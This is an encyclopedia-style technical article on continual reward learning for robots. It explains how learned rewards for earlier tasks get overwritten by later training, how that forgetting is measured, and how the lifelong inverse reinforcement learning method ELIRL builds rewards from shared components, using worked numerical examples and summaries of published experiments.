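# Continual reward learning across robot tasks and the forgetting of earlier preferences

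## How a robot learns a reward, and how a later task can overwrite it

Continual reward learning is the problem of inferring what people want from a robot across a series of tasks, without letting later tasks erase what the robot learned in earlier ones. It combines two lines of research. In reward learning, a machine infers its objective from human demonstrations, corrections or comparisons, so nobody has to write the objective by hand. In continual learning, a system trains on one task after another, and much of the field's work addresses catastrophic forgetting, a severe loss of earlier learning caused by training on new data.

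A household robot is carrying a hot drink from the kitchen to an armchair, across a living room where someone is sitting. A reward function scores how desirable states, actions or trajectories are, where a trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions along the way. A policy is the rule by which the robot chooses its actions. In the standard formulation, given in *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the reward function maps a state and an action to a number, the policy maps a state to probabilities over actions, and reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. A robot may have both, or only a policy if it copies demonstrations directly.

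Scoring raw camera images is hard, so many reward functions work on features, which are measured properties of behaviour such as speed or closeness to a person. The simplest kind is linear, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. A negative weight on speed lowers the reward when the robot moves fast, and a larger negative weight on closeness lowers it even more when the robot crowds the person. If a neural network learns the scoring from data, researchers usually call it a reward model.

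### Two ways to infer a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward that would explain demonstrated behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds good behaviour for a given reward. If the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of features such as speed, the algorithm starts with some weights, works out how a robot would behave under them, and compares that behaviour with the demonstrator's. If the simulated robot moves faster than the person did, the algorithm lowers the weight on speed and repeats the comparison. Many rewards can explain the same demonstrations (a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour equally good), so every IRL method needs a further assumption to pick one. Maximum entropy IRL, for example, assumes that better trajectories are exponentially more likely. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) describes a Bayesian variant for robots,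 in which the learner keeps a probability distribution over the reward weights and updates it whenever the user ranks some behaviours.

Rankings lead to the other main route, preference-based reinforcement learning. A person watches two pieces of behaviour, a and b, and picks the better one. The learner fits a reward model to many such choices and then trains a policy on it. The usual link between reward and choice is the Bradley-Terry model:

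P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1.4 gives 0.80, and a deficit of 2 gives 0.12. Because only the difference matters, adding ten points to every behaviour's reward changes no prediction, and the raw output of a reward model means little by itself.

*FLoRA* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2025) applies the model to short segments of a robot's trajectory. It sums the predicted rewards over each segment, lets the person declare a tie, and trains the network to minimise cross-entropy. For a clear choice, this loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that choice. If the reward is linear, a gradient step on this loss moves the weights in the direction of the feature difference (preferred behaviour minus rejected behaviour). The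 difference is multiplied by the step size and by the probability that the model gives to the rejected behaviour, so a confident mistake produces a large correction.

### Tasks that arrive one at a time

Standard training assumes that every example is a random draw from one fixed distribution, so examples from all tasks stay mixed throughout training and the weights settle at values that balance performance across tasks. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) drops that assumption. Its learner sees a long run of examples from one task before the next begins, and a user may query it at any time about any task, past or present.

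In continual reward learning, a robot receives data one task at a time, has limited or no access to earlier data, and may be tested again on any earlier task. *Learning Vision-based Robotic Manipulation Tasks Sequentially in Offline Reinforcement Learning Settings* (2023) uses a strict version of this setting, in which a robot learning a manipulation task can use only that task's data. Pan and colleagues point out that limited resources are part of the problem, because an agent with unlimited resources could avoid it by storing all its data and training a separate model for each task.

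The order of training alone can substantially reduce a robot's success on earlier tasks. In *LIBERO-PeRM*, a simulated benchmark of household preferences, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the pretrained robot model π0.5 on two collections of demonstrations, one of ordinary tasks and one of tasks with a stated preference. When they trained on the ordinary tasks first and the preference tasks second, success on tasks without a preference was 52%. When they mixed the two collections, it was 91%. However, mixing led to 67% success on motion preferences such as speed, compared with 90% for a model trained on the preference tasks alone. The figures come from repeated evaluations of fixed models, so they do not include variation between training runs, though such variation is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly forty points.

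### Two tasks and one pair of weights

In an invented example, a robot's reward is linear in two features, speed and nearness to a person, both in arbitrary units. Task A is carrying hot drinks past a seated resident, and training on it has left the weights at w = (−1, −2). One comparison represents the rest of that training. The resident preferred a slow pass, with speed 0.5 and nearness 0.3, to a fast pass, with speed 1.5 and nearness 0.5. Subtracting the fast pass's features from the slow pass's gives (−1, −0.2), so the slow pass's reward is higher by 1.4, and the model gives the resident's choice a probability of 0.80.

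In task B, the robot brings a ringing phone. The resident prefers the run that is one unit faster and half a unit nearer, a difference of (1, 0.5). Under the weights from task A, that run scores 2 points lower than the other, so the model gives the resident's choice a probability of only 0.12. A gradient step of size 1 adds 0.88 times (1, 0.5) to the weights. Two more steps follow, each smaller than the last because the model now gives the resident's choice a higher probability.

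| Steps on task B | Weights (speed, nearness) | Probability of the task B choice | Probability of the task A choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1.00, −2.00) | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| 1 | (−0.12, −1.56) | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| 2 | (0.59, −1.20) | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 3 | (1.09, −0.95) | 0.65 | 0.29 |

After three steps, the model has learned task B only moderately well, and it now gets task A wrong. It rewards speed instead of penalizing it, and its penalty on nearness has halved. No one revised the preference about hot drinks, and the three training steps included no comparisons about them.

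This happens because both tasks use the same two weights. Interference is a change made for one task that alters a model's scores on another. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato test for it by computing the inner product of the loss gradients on the new and old tasks. If it is negative, a small gradient step on the new task will raise the loss on the old one. In the example, the sign depends only on the two feature differences, whose inner product is 1 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−0.2) = −1.1, so every small step on task B raises the loss on task A.

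Their method keeps a few examples from each old task and, when the sign is negative, replaces the update with the closest one that doesn't raise the old loss. Here, it would change the direction from (1, 0.5) to roughly (−0.06, 0.29). The hot-drink comparison would stay at 0.80, and the phone comparison would still improve, but at about a fourteenth of the original rate.

A neural reward model has far more than two weights, and interference in it can be partial. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) trains language models on one set of preferences and then another, using direct preference optimisation, which fits a policy to comparisons and treats the policy itself as an implicit reward. The average margin between preferred and rejected answers on helpfulness fell from 0.731 to 0.228 after training on harmlessness. In the opposite order, the harmlessness margin fell only from 0.925 to 0.707.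 Both margins shrank but stayed positive, unlike the outright reversal in the two-weight example, and the size of the drop depended heavily on which preference came first.

### Overwriting, a change of mind and a missing task label

Suppose the resident now says she would like her tea brought quickly. The model should then lower the probability of the slow pass from 0.80. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) calls this preference drift. In its formal model, the user has a hidden preference state that may change at any moment, so an agent has to add new preferences and revise old ones, for example when the user's favourite drink changes.

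A model can end up with the same weights whether a user changed her mind or later training accidentally overwrote her preference. Telling the two apart requires evidence from outside the model. If the resident is asked again about hot drinks and gives her old answer, the model has lost a preference she still holds. Tests of forgetting are not enough to judge a method, because a system that never changes an old score would pass them all but fail to adapt when a user changes her mind.

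A reward model can also fail on an earlier task because its inputs don't identify the task, which looks like forgetting but has a different cause. In the example, the inputs are speed and nearness, and neither shows whether the robot is holding a cup or a phone. Weights such as (−0.3, 1) satisfy both comparisons, so a model trained on the two together could have learned both, and the loss came purely from the order of training. But suppose task A includes one more comparison, in which two passes have equal speed and the resident prefers the more distant one. This comparison requires a negative weight on nearness, while the hot-drink and phone comparisons together require a positive one. No linear reward on these features can satisfy all three, however much old data the robot keeps.

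In that case, the model needs information about the task. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato attach a task descriptor to each example, which can be anything from a number to a paragraph of text, because the same input may call for different answers in different tasks. Pan and colleagues distinguish settings where the learner is given the task's identity at test time from task-agnostic settings, where it is not. To check whether the order of training is to blame, one can train a copy of the model on all the data at once. If that copy also fails on task A, the problem lies in the inputs, the model's capacity or the preferences themselves.

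### How a damaged reward reaches behaviour

Altering the reward does not by itself change how the robot moves. If the robot stored a policy for hot drinks before it learned task B, that policy still takes the slow route because its own parameters have not changed. The robot's behavior changes when it retrains the policy on the altered reward, or when it plans with that reward by scoring several candidate trajectories and choosing the best. Under the final weights in the example, the slow pass scores 0.26 and the fast pass 1.16, so the planner picks the fast one and the robot carries hot tea past the resident at three times the speed she chose.

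Even slow forgetting in a reward can spoil an agent's behaviour. Hwang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity*, tested this with a curiosity reward, which rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. The reward for each state fell as the agent visited it more often, and the researchers introduced forgetting by shrinking the visit counts slightly at every iteration. In a small maze of connected rooms, the agent without forgetting reached a score of 0.6 within ten million steps, while shrinking the counts by 0.1% per iteration brought the score close to zero. A curiosity reward expresses no human preference, and its effect on exploration may make it unusually fragile, but the experiment changes only the reward's memory. For rewards learned from people, Marta and colleagues use the term catastrophic reward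 forgetting for the severe form, in which a policy trained on the altered reward fails the original task.

An agent can also forget its policy for a task while its learned reward stays intact. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, trained agents on four small gridworld tasks in sequence while keeping all past experience in a buffer. These agents learn a model of their environment, including a reward predictor, and train their policy inside it. On the task they forgot most, the reward predictor separated successful from unsuccessful steps about as well at the end as when the task was new (the ratios of final to earlier separation were 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01 across three runs). The policy's return on that task had dropped to 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25, below the passing score of 0.6.

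Nijjer then froze the learned model and tried to restore the skill from it. Further reinforcement learning failed in all three runs, but training the agent to imitate the best of its imagined trajectories worked in all three. So the usual training may fail to recover a policy even from a sound reward. The study is a single-author preprint with three runs per experiment, the tasks are tiny, and the reward came from the environment rather than from people. The result also depends on the buffer, because without it the agent's internal representations of old tasks were overwritten too.

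Reward forgetting and policy forgetting are separate, and each needs its own measurement. Most of the literature concerns the policy. The methods table in Pan and colleagues has more than fifty entries for approaches that store or transfer policies, and seven for those that store or transfer rewards.

Even for policies, the usual measure, success rate, can fail to show that a preference has been lost. The robot in the example still delivers the tea, so its success rate stays perfect. Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*, found the same pattern in a pretrained robot policy that obeyed commands such as "grasp low". On a new task, the policy at first followed the command about grasp height in 88% of trials and completed the task in 85%. The team then fine-tuned it on a hundred demonstrations whose instructions named the task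 but not the preference. Success rose to 95%, but preference following fell to 50%, which is what a policy would score if it ignored a command with two options.

When the researchers restored preference labels to the fine-tuning data, using a frozen copy of the model to guess them, preference following stayed at 90% and task success was again 95%. The network could therefore do both, and preference following had been lost because the fine-tuning data lacked those labels. Hong and colleagues tested only the new task, not the old ones, and their system has no separate reward model, so the results apply only to behaviour.

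Li and colleagues found that a robot can score high on task completion and low on preference satisfaction. Without any preference training, π0.5 completed 97.5% of the tasks that specified a manner of movement and every task that specified a way of performing a skill, but its preference satisfaction was about 25% in both. π0.5 had never learned these preferences, so the low satisfaction was not due to forgetting. A test that measured only task completion would still have given it a nearly perfect score.

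A policy's good behaviour is weak evidence that the reward it was trained on is correct. In a gridworld experiment in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), a learned reward gave markedly different values from the true one, yet policies trained on either earned almost the same return. The paper also describes a change of environment in which the learned reward would fail completely. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) conclude that researchers should test a learned reward by retraining on it from scratch, because a policy trained alongside a reward model can look fine even when that model cannot train a new policy.

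Later evidence is more reassuring. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used rewards corrected by human feedback to train new policies, which were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose simulation, however, performance deteriorated when policy training ran much longer than it had while the reward was being learned. Results from a retraining test should therefore include how long the policy was trained. Measuring forgetting also requires running the same test before the later task, to check that the reward could train a new policy in the first place.

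### Measuring the loss

The common yardstick is backward transfer, the change in performance on earlier tasks after later ones are learned. Write p(i, j) for the score on task j once the learner has finished task i, and let there be N tasks in all. Then:

BWT = (1 / (N − 1)) × the sum, over tasks i = 1 to N − 1, of (p(N, i) − p(i, i))

Each term compares the final score on a task with the score just after the learner finished it. A negative average means forgetting, and a positive one means that later tasks improved the scores on earlier ones. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced the measure for image classifiers, and one of their results parallels the table above. When a single network learned twenty sets of rotated digits, more training on each set led to more forgetting, with a backward transfer of −0.08 after one pass over each set and −0.40 after five.

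The formula measures policy forgetting if the score p is a policy's success rate, and reward forgetting if p is a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from the old task. In the two-task example, using the probability the model assigns to the resident's choice as the score gives 0.29 − 0.80 = −0.51. Scoring the model 1 if it ranks the pair correctly and 0 otherwise gives −1, the worst possible value.

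An average can also hide a serious loss on one task. Nijjer's agents retained three of their four tasks but failed the same one in every run. A gain on one task can also cancel a loss on another, so Pan and colleagues define a separate forgetting score that counts each task's losses and sets its gains to zero.

How much a robot appears to have forgotten also depends on the baseline. *Dream to Remember* (2026), which adapts pretrained robot policies, reserves "forgetting" for the drop in performance since the robot learned the task and uses "retention" for the change relative to the original, unadapted policy. If a robot scores 40% on a task before training, 80% after training on it and 60% at the end, it has forgotten 20 points but still scores 20 points higher than the original policy.

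Methods for reducing forgetting fall into a few families, which researchers often combine. Replay trains again on stored or regenerated data from earlier tasks. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent that learned four parking manoeuvres in turn kept the old ones as long as enough of their samples remained in its buffer. Regularisation penalises changes to parameters or outputs that earlier tasks depend on. For example, *Learning Vision-based Robotic Manipulation Tasks Sequentially in Offline Reinforcement Learning Settings* adds a quadratic penalty to the policy's loss from the second task onward. Parameter isolation freezes old parameters and learns each new task or preference in added ones. Hwang and colleagues do something similar when an agent enters unfamiliar territory, storing one curiosity module and starting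 a new one.

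## Lifelong inverse reinforcement learning: rewards built from shared components

In the example of the hot drink and the ringing phone, both tasks used the same two weights, so training on the phone overwrote what the robot had learned about the drink. Separate weights for each task would prevent that, but the robot couldn't use what it learned in one task to help with the next, and its owner would have to demonstrate every task from scratch.

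*Lifelong Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mendez, Shivkumar and Eaton, 2018) introduced Efficient Lifelong IRL (ELIRL), an algorithm that builds the reward for each task from learned latent components that several tasks share. Each task has its own coefficients, which set how much each component contributes to its reward. In the paper's example, a household robot learns to load the dishwasher and later to set the table. Both chores involve crockery, so the first should make the second easier to learn, and the second might even improve the robot's understanding of the first.

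### A single-task estimate from maximum entropy IRL

When a new task arrives, ELIRL first treats it as if it were the only one. It fits a linear reward to the new demonstrations with the method of *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), which gives every trajectory a probability that grows exponentially with its reward:

P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · x(ζ)) / Z(θ)

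Here ζ is a trajectory, x(ζ) is the sum of its features over all its steps, and θ is the vector of weights. Z(θ) is the sum of the exponential term over all possible trajectories, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. If only two trajectories are possible, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

Many distributions over trajectories can reproduce the demonstrator's average feature counts. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preferences beyond those needed to match these counts. They illustrate this with three equally good paths from A to B, two of which share a first step. A model that assigns probabilities action by action gives the separate path 50% and the other two 25% each. The maximum entropy model gives each path a third.

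Training uses gradient ascent to raise the probability of the demonstrated trajectories. The gradient for each weight is the demonstrator's average count for that feature minus the expected count under the current weights. The fit is best when the two counts match for every feature. To compute the expected counts, the algorithm works backwards from the possible end states to find the probability of each action, then forwards from the start to find how often the robot would visit each state. Both passes need a model of where each action leads. If actions have random outcomes, the method also assumes that this randomness has little effect on the demonstrator's choices.

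Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on over 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They fitted one set of weights to trips with many different destinations, assuming that a driver's dislike of hard left turns, for example, does not depend on the destination. On held-out trips, the predicted route matched an average of 79% of the distance the driver covered, compared with 72% for a model that always picked the fastest route. One reward could serve every trip because only the destination changed, whereas ELIRL is meant for tasks whose rewards differ.

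For each task t, ELIRL fits weights α(t) and computes H(t), the Hessian (matrix of second derivatives) of the loss, which measures how quickly the fit to the demonstrations worsens as the weights move away from α(t). In maximum entropy IRL, this matrix equals the covariance of the feature counts. Mendez and colleagues estimate it by computing the best policy for α(t) and sampling trajectories from it. If speed varies a lot between the sampled trajectories, H(t) has a large entry for speed, and the final weight on speed must stay close to its estimate. If nearness to people never varies, its entry is zero and the demonstrations don't constrain that weight.

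### Shared components and separate coefficients

ELIRL then factors the reward weights for each task:

θ(t) = L s(t)

L is a matrix with one row per feature and one column per component, and s(t) is the task's list of coefficients. With d features and k components, the part of the reward that belongs to one task alone has k numbers instead of d. The algorithm looks for the L and the coefficients that minimise this objective, where N is the number of tasks so far:

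(1/N) × the sum over tasks t of [ (α(t) − L s(t))ᵀ H(t) (α(t) − L s(t)) + μ‖s(t)‖₁ ] + λ‖L‖²

The first term is a squared distance between the single-task estimate and the weights rebuilt from the shared components. H(t) scales the penalty for an error by how tightly the demonstrations constrained the weights in that direction. The term approximates the original loss on the demonstrations, so the algorithm no longer needs the demonstrations. The second term is μ times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. It makes s(t) sparse by pushing many coefficients to exactly zero, so each task uses only a few components. The third term is λ times the sum of the squared entries of L. Without it, the algorithm could make the coefficients, and therefore their penalty, arbitrarily small by enlarging L.

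For each new task, ELIRL goes through four steps:

1. Run maximum entropy IRL on the demonstrations to get α(t) and H(t).
2. Hold L fixed and find the coefficients s(t) that minimise the first two terms for this task. This is a standard regression problem, known as the LASSO, and computers solve it quickly.
3. Hold the coefficients of all tasks fixed and find the L that minimises the whole objective.
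4. Multiply L by s(t) to get the task's reward, and compute a policy for it.

The middle two steps come from *ELLA* (Ruvolo and Eaton, 2013), which introduced them for classification and regression. Each finished task adds a matrix and a vector to running totals, which are enough to solve for L, so the computation needed for each update does not grow with the number of tasks. Earlier tasks also keep their influence, because every update of L gives each of them the same weight as the new one.

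Ruvolo and Eaton compared their algorithm with one that trained on all tasks at once. Across four data sets, their algorithm reached between 97.7% and 99.7% of the accuracy of joint training, so learning the tasks in sequence reduced accuracy only slightly. Mendez and colleagues rely on results of this kind from supervised and reinforcement learning, and did not compare ELIRL with a jointly trained version.

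The weighting by H(t) lets one task fill gaps in another. Suppose L has a single column, (−1, −2), which penalises speed and, more heavily, nearness to people. In a new task, the demonstrations vary in speed but never in nearness, so α is (−1.5, 0) and H gives the second number no weight. Leaving aside the penalty on coefficients, the best s is 1.5, and the task's reward becomes (−1.5, −3). The reward now penalises nearness, although nobody demonstrated that preference in this task. If the owner wants the robot to keep its distance here too, she can give fewer demonstrations. If she doesn't, the shared component has introduced an error, which researchers call negative transfer.

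### How a later task changes an earlier reward

After ELIRL finishes a task, it keeps s(t) fixed but continues to update the shared matrix L. Because the task's weights θ(t) are L times s(t), a change ΔL shifts them by ΔL times s(t). Updating one column therefore alters the reward of every earlier task with a non-zero coefficient on it, even though the robot has seen no new data about those tasks. Sparse coefficients limit this effect because a task with a zero coefficient on a column is unaffected when that column changes.

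The change can make old rewards more accurate, because later tasks may refine a component that was poorly estimated from the first few. Ruvolo and Eaton call this reverse transfer, and it corresponds to positive backward transfer. But the update to L is a compromise between all tasks, so it can also make the reward for a particular old task less accurate.

Mendez and colleagues added an optional repair. Before the robot repeats an old task, it can run step 2 again with the current L and replace the old coefficients. It does not have to rerun IRL, because the regression uses only L, α(t) and H(t). However, the robot must keep α(t) and H(t) for every task it may be asked to repeat, and these can be large. In Objectworld, the larger of their two main test environments, a task has 217 features and H(t) has 23,653 distinct entries, whereas the task's 32 demonstrations contain only 512 state-action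 pairs. Compared with keeping the demonstrations, this method mainly saves computing time.

An invented example with two features, speed and nearness, shows how far the repair can go. It has one component, no sparsity penalty, and the identity matrix as H, so both features count equally. The old task's estimate is α = (−2, 0.4), a strong preference for moving slowly and a mild one for staying close. At first L is (−1, 0.2) and s is 2, which reproduces α exactly. Later tasks move L to (−0.6, 0.8).

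| Stage | L | s | Reward weights | Distance from α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the old task | (−1, 0.2) | 2 | (−2, 0.4) | 0 |
| After later tasks | (−0.6, 0.8) | 2 | (−1.2, 1.6) | 1.44 |
| After re-optimising s | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1.52 | (−0.91, 1.22) | 1.36 |

The objective squares these distances, giving 2.08 before the repair and 1.85 after it. The repair achieves little because α lies outside the span of L, so no multiple of (−0.6, 0.8) equals (−2, 0.4). Suppose one pass across the room is a unit faster and a unit nearer than another. The original reward scored the faster pass 1.6 points lower. After the later tasks it scores 0.4 points higher, and after the repair it still scores 0.3 points higher. With a single component, changing s from 2 to 1.52 only shrinks the reward, so it cannot reverse the ranking of any two trajectories.

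If L had a second column pointing in a different direction, some combination of the two columns would equal α and the repair would be complete. In general, the old reward can be recovered only as far as the current components can still express it. If there are too few components, or if they have all shifted to fit later tasks, some error is permanent.

A robot that has kept α(t) could also ignore L and use α(t) itself as the reward. This is plain maximum entropy IRL, and no later task can alter it. The robot could therefore always return to its single-task estimate without storing anything more than the repair already requires. The argument for using L s(t) instead is that it may be more accurate, because α(t) depends on the demonstrations of one task alone. Whether sharing improves accuracy has to be tested, and a fair test of harm would compare the final reward with both α(t) and the reward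 the robot had just after learning the task.

Ruvolo and Eaton also prove that the change in L when task number T arrives is at most proportional to 1/T, so the hundredth task should disturb old rewards much less than the fifth. But the sum of 1/T over tasks 101 to 1,000 is about 2.3, almost the same as over tasks 11 to 100, so this bound alone does not rule out a large total drift. The proof also assumes that tasks are drawn independently from one distribution. A household that teaches its robot every kitchen chore before any garden chore would violate that assumption.

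### Two hundred simulated tasks

Mendez and colleagues needed many tasks with known rewards, so they used simulations. Objectworld is a 32 by 32 grid scattered with objects. Each object has an outer colour, which determines the reward in the surrounding 5 by 5 cells, and an inner colour, which is a distraction. Each of the 100 tasks uses two to four outer colours, with each colour's reward drawn at random between −10 and 5. Highway simulates 100 drivers, one per task, on a three-lane road with a choice of four speeds. Each driver prefers one of the two outer lanes and either the second or fourth speed, and the strength of each preference is random. In both environments, an action has its intended effect 70% of the time and a random one otherwise.

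The learners received 32 demonstrations per task in Objectworld and 256 in Highway. Each demonstration was 16 steps long and came from a policy that was optimal for the true reward. The baselines were maximum entropy IRL, run on each task separately, and GPIRL, a single-task method that uses Gaussian processes to represent non-linear rewards. The researchers repeated the experiments over 20 random task orders.

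They judged each learned reward in two ways. First, they put the learned and true rewards on the same scale and measured the difference between them. Second, they trained a new policy on the learned reward, in a new random layout of the environment, and compared its return with that of a policy trained on the true reward. McKinney and colleagues later recommended this kind of retraining test. ELIRL is one of the few methods in this area for which the reward was tested directly, as well as the behaviour.

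After enough tasks, ELIRL's rewards were more accurate than those of maximum entropy IRL, and the policies trained on them earned more. With re-optimised coefficients, ELIRL also outperformed GPIRL. The extra computation was small:

| Method | Objectworld, seconds per task | Highway, seconds per task |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy IRL | 16.6 | 18.3 |
| ELIRL | 17.1 | 21.4 |
| ELIRL with re-optimised coefficients | 17.1 | 21.4 |
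| GPIRL | 1,008.2 | 392.1 |

The single-task estimate in step 1 takes up most of ELIRL's running time. Re-optimising the coefficients added about a hundredth of a second per task in Objectworld, so there is little reason to skip it if the robot has kept the necessary matrices.

The improvement over maximum entropy IRL is an average over all 100 tasks, including tasks that had not yet contributed to L, so it does not isolate how the rewards for old tasks changed. Mendez and colleagues measured that change as reverse transfer, which is the error in a task's reward when the robot first learned it minus the error after all 100 tasks. They plotted it by the task's position in the sequence. A positive value means that the old reward had improved.

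Later tasks generally made earlier rewards more accurate. The exceptions were some of the earliest tasks, whose rewards became less accurate when their coefficients stayed fixed. Re-optimisation reduced these losses and enlarged the gains on other tasks. One likely reason for the early losses is that the algorithm starts by filling the columns of L with the single-task estimates of the first k tasks. Those tasks therefore begin with an almost exact fit, as in the invented example, but their coefficients suit columns that later tasks change. Ruvolo and Eaton had found a similar pattern in classification and regression, where the earliest tasks gained most and later learning rarely reduced the accuracy of models learned early.

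The plots are limited as evidence about forgetting. Each point averages over 20 task orders, and a different task may occupy the same position in each, so small gains in 19 orders could hide a severe loss on one task in the other. The plots also show only the error in the reward. Mendez and colleagues did not separately report how well new policies performed on old tasks, and a small reward error can matter a great deal if it reverses a choice the policy makes often.

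Random orders also make the problem easier, because they mix different sorts of task from the beginning. In a harder test, the researchers extended the method to tasks with different features by adding a matrix for each group of tasks that translates the shared components into that group's features. They built 40 versions of Objectworld, with grids from 5 to 24 cells wide and either three or five outer colours, and gave each version ten tasks with 16 demonstrations per task. Sharing across the versions made the rewards more accurate than sharing within each version alone. Re-optimisation mattered here because moving to a different version could change L substantially. The order was again random, so no experiment finished training on one family of tasks before starting another.

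### The tray and the bin

In one of the three published NIPS (2018) reviews of *Lifelong Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the reviewer discussed the paper's example of a shared reward, a penalty for dropping an object. Dropping something is bad when the robot is delivering a tray, but right when it is holding rubbish over a bin. This raises the question of what happens to a shared component when tasks require opposite rewards for the same action.

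The factorisation handles disagreement between tasks well because its coefficients can be negative. The same component can therefore count against an action in one task and in favour of it in another. The experiments included such disagreements. Objectworld draws each colour's reward between −10 and 5, so about a third of the draws are positive, and a colour that attracts the robot in one task will often repel it in another. Highway drivers also disagree about lanes and speeds.

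Evidence from another method supports keeping the tasks' rewards separate. *Multi-task Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) includes a baseline that fits one reward to pooled demonstrations from three environments (A, B and a combination of the two). The pooled reward worked well in the combined environment, where a policy suited to either A or B was nearly optimal. In A and B, it did not lead to a positive return in any of five runs.

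Changing the sign of a coefficient can be too crude, though. While clearing up, the robot should drop litter into the bin but still not drop a cup on the floor. If the only relevant feature is "object dropped", a positive coefficient rewards both throughout the task. The robot needs features that distinguish the two events, such as an additional feature for an object landing in the bin. One shared component can then penalise all dropping, with a weight of −1 in both tasks, and another can reward landing in the bin, with a weight of 2 when clearing up and 0 when delivering a tray. A cup dropped on the floor scores −1 in either task, and litter dropped in the bin scores +1 when clearing up.

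ELIRL can represent this solution but may not find it, because its components need not correspond to single preferences. When Mendez and colleagues displayed three of the components learned in Objectworld, one responded to orange objects, another to green and yellow ones, and the third to green, blue and yellow ones. If a household robot's only component for dropping also penalized noise, reversing the component's sign at the bin would reward noise as well. Other components could cancel the reward for noise if the robot had already learned components from earlier tasks that separate dropping from noise. The risk is greatest early on, when the columns of L are still close to the complete rewards of the first few tasks.

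### Demonstrations, dynamics and the number of components

The same reviewer pointed out that none of the demonstrations came from humans, a problem the factorisation does not solve. The simulated demonstrators were optimal for a reward that was linear in a few known factors, while people are inconsistent and may care about things the features omit. The taxi data of Ziebart and colleagues shows that the underlying method can learn from real behaviour, but it does not test whether components extracted from many people's imperfect demonstrations stay accurate over a hundred tasks. In their conclusion, Mendez and colleagues leave human demonstrations to future work.

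The reviewer also doubted that people would provide so many demonstrations. With 100 tasks, the totals are 3,200 in Objectworld and 25,600 in Highway. This objection bears on the method's stated aim, which was to spare users from giving numerous demonstrations. The main experiments gave every learner the same number, so they show that sharing produced better rewards from equal data but don't directly show that it reduced the number of demonstrations needed.

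In principle, the factorisation should reduce the burden, because the robot can take much of a new task's reward from L and needs only enough information to choose a few coefficients. ELIRL limits this benefit by fitting all d weights of α(t) before it uses L. An experiment in the paper's appendix did use only five demonstrations per task, on 30 tasks in an 8-by-8 grid. ELIRL learned more accurate rewards than an earlier multi-task method, MTMLIRL, and took about 1.1 seconds per task, compared with 1,239 for MTMLIRL. The smaller grid makes the problem much easier, so the result is weak evidence of how ELIRL would perform on household chores.

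Other researchers have reduced the number of demonstrations much further. In *Multi-task Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrations from related environments let the learner find a near-optimal policy after two trajectories from the target environment, while a learner without them needed at least 50. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019) report in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* that their method can infer the reward for a new task from a single demonstration if the task is similar in structure to the training tasks. *Basis for Intentions* (2022), which is closer to ELIRL in form, multiplies learned features by a vector of the demonstrator's preferences and uses earlier experience of other tasks to reduce the number of demonstrations needed. These results make the reviewer's objection look less serious for shared rewards in general, but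 they concern how quickly a learner picks up a new task, not whether it retains its rewards for old tasks through a long sequence of updates.

A third reviewer noted that ELIRL assumes a known transition model, meaning that the robot can predict the results of its actions. Maximum entropy IRL needs this model to compute expected feature counts, and ELIRL needs it again to estimate H(t). Such a model is readily available for a grid but not for a kitchen with wet plates and moving people. The objection applies only to the method in step 1, because the factorisation can use an estimate α(t) and a matrix H(t) from any method that supplies them. Mendez and colleagues showed this by replacing the step 1 method with an IRL method designed for continuous spaces. On 50 navigation tasks, ELIRL again did better than the single-task method once it had seen enough tasks. The replacement still requires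 the derivatives of the reward with respect to the demonstrator's actions, and therefore some knowledge of what those actions do.

The same reviewer asked how to choose k, the number of components, and what value the experiments had used. The published paper says only that domain knowledge guided the choice. Choosing k this way is easy in Objectworld, where the designers know there are five relevant colours, but a robot's owner cannot know how many distinct preferences her future requests will involve. The choice also affects forgetting, because k limits how many independent directions L can hold and therefore how many old rewards re-optimisation can recover. The reviewer also asked whether sharing components between policies learned by imitation would work as well as sharing them between rewards, and that question remains open.

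### One fixed human reward

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had divided the reward differently. They assume that a person has one fixed reward θ⋆, which covers matters such as safety and courtesy and applies to every task, and that each task adds a reward R, which the agent already knows. The correct reward is θ⋆ + R. The agent proposes a policy for each task, and the person gives a demonstration only if the policy is worse than the best one by more than some tolerance ε. The agent keeps a set of the possible values of θ⋆ and acts on the centre of that set. Each demonstration rules out part of the set, and the total number of mistakes is at most on the order of d² log(d/ε), whatever the tasks and their order. Forgetting is impossible under these assumptions, because a later demonstration can only narrow the set and never excludes the true θ⋆. However,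 if the person changes her mind, her new preference may lie in a region that the agent has already ruled out. To handle the tray and the bin, whoever writes R must also know in advance that clearing up needs a reward large enough to outweigh the general penalty on dropping things. ELIRL learns such differences from demonstrations, but gives up the guarantee for individual tasks.

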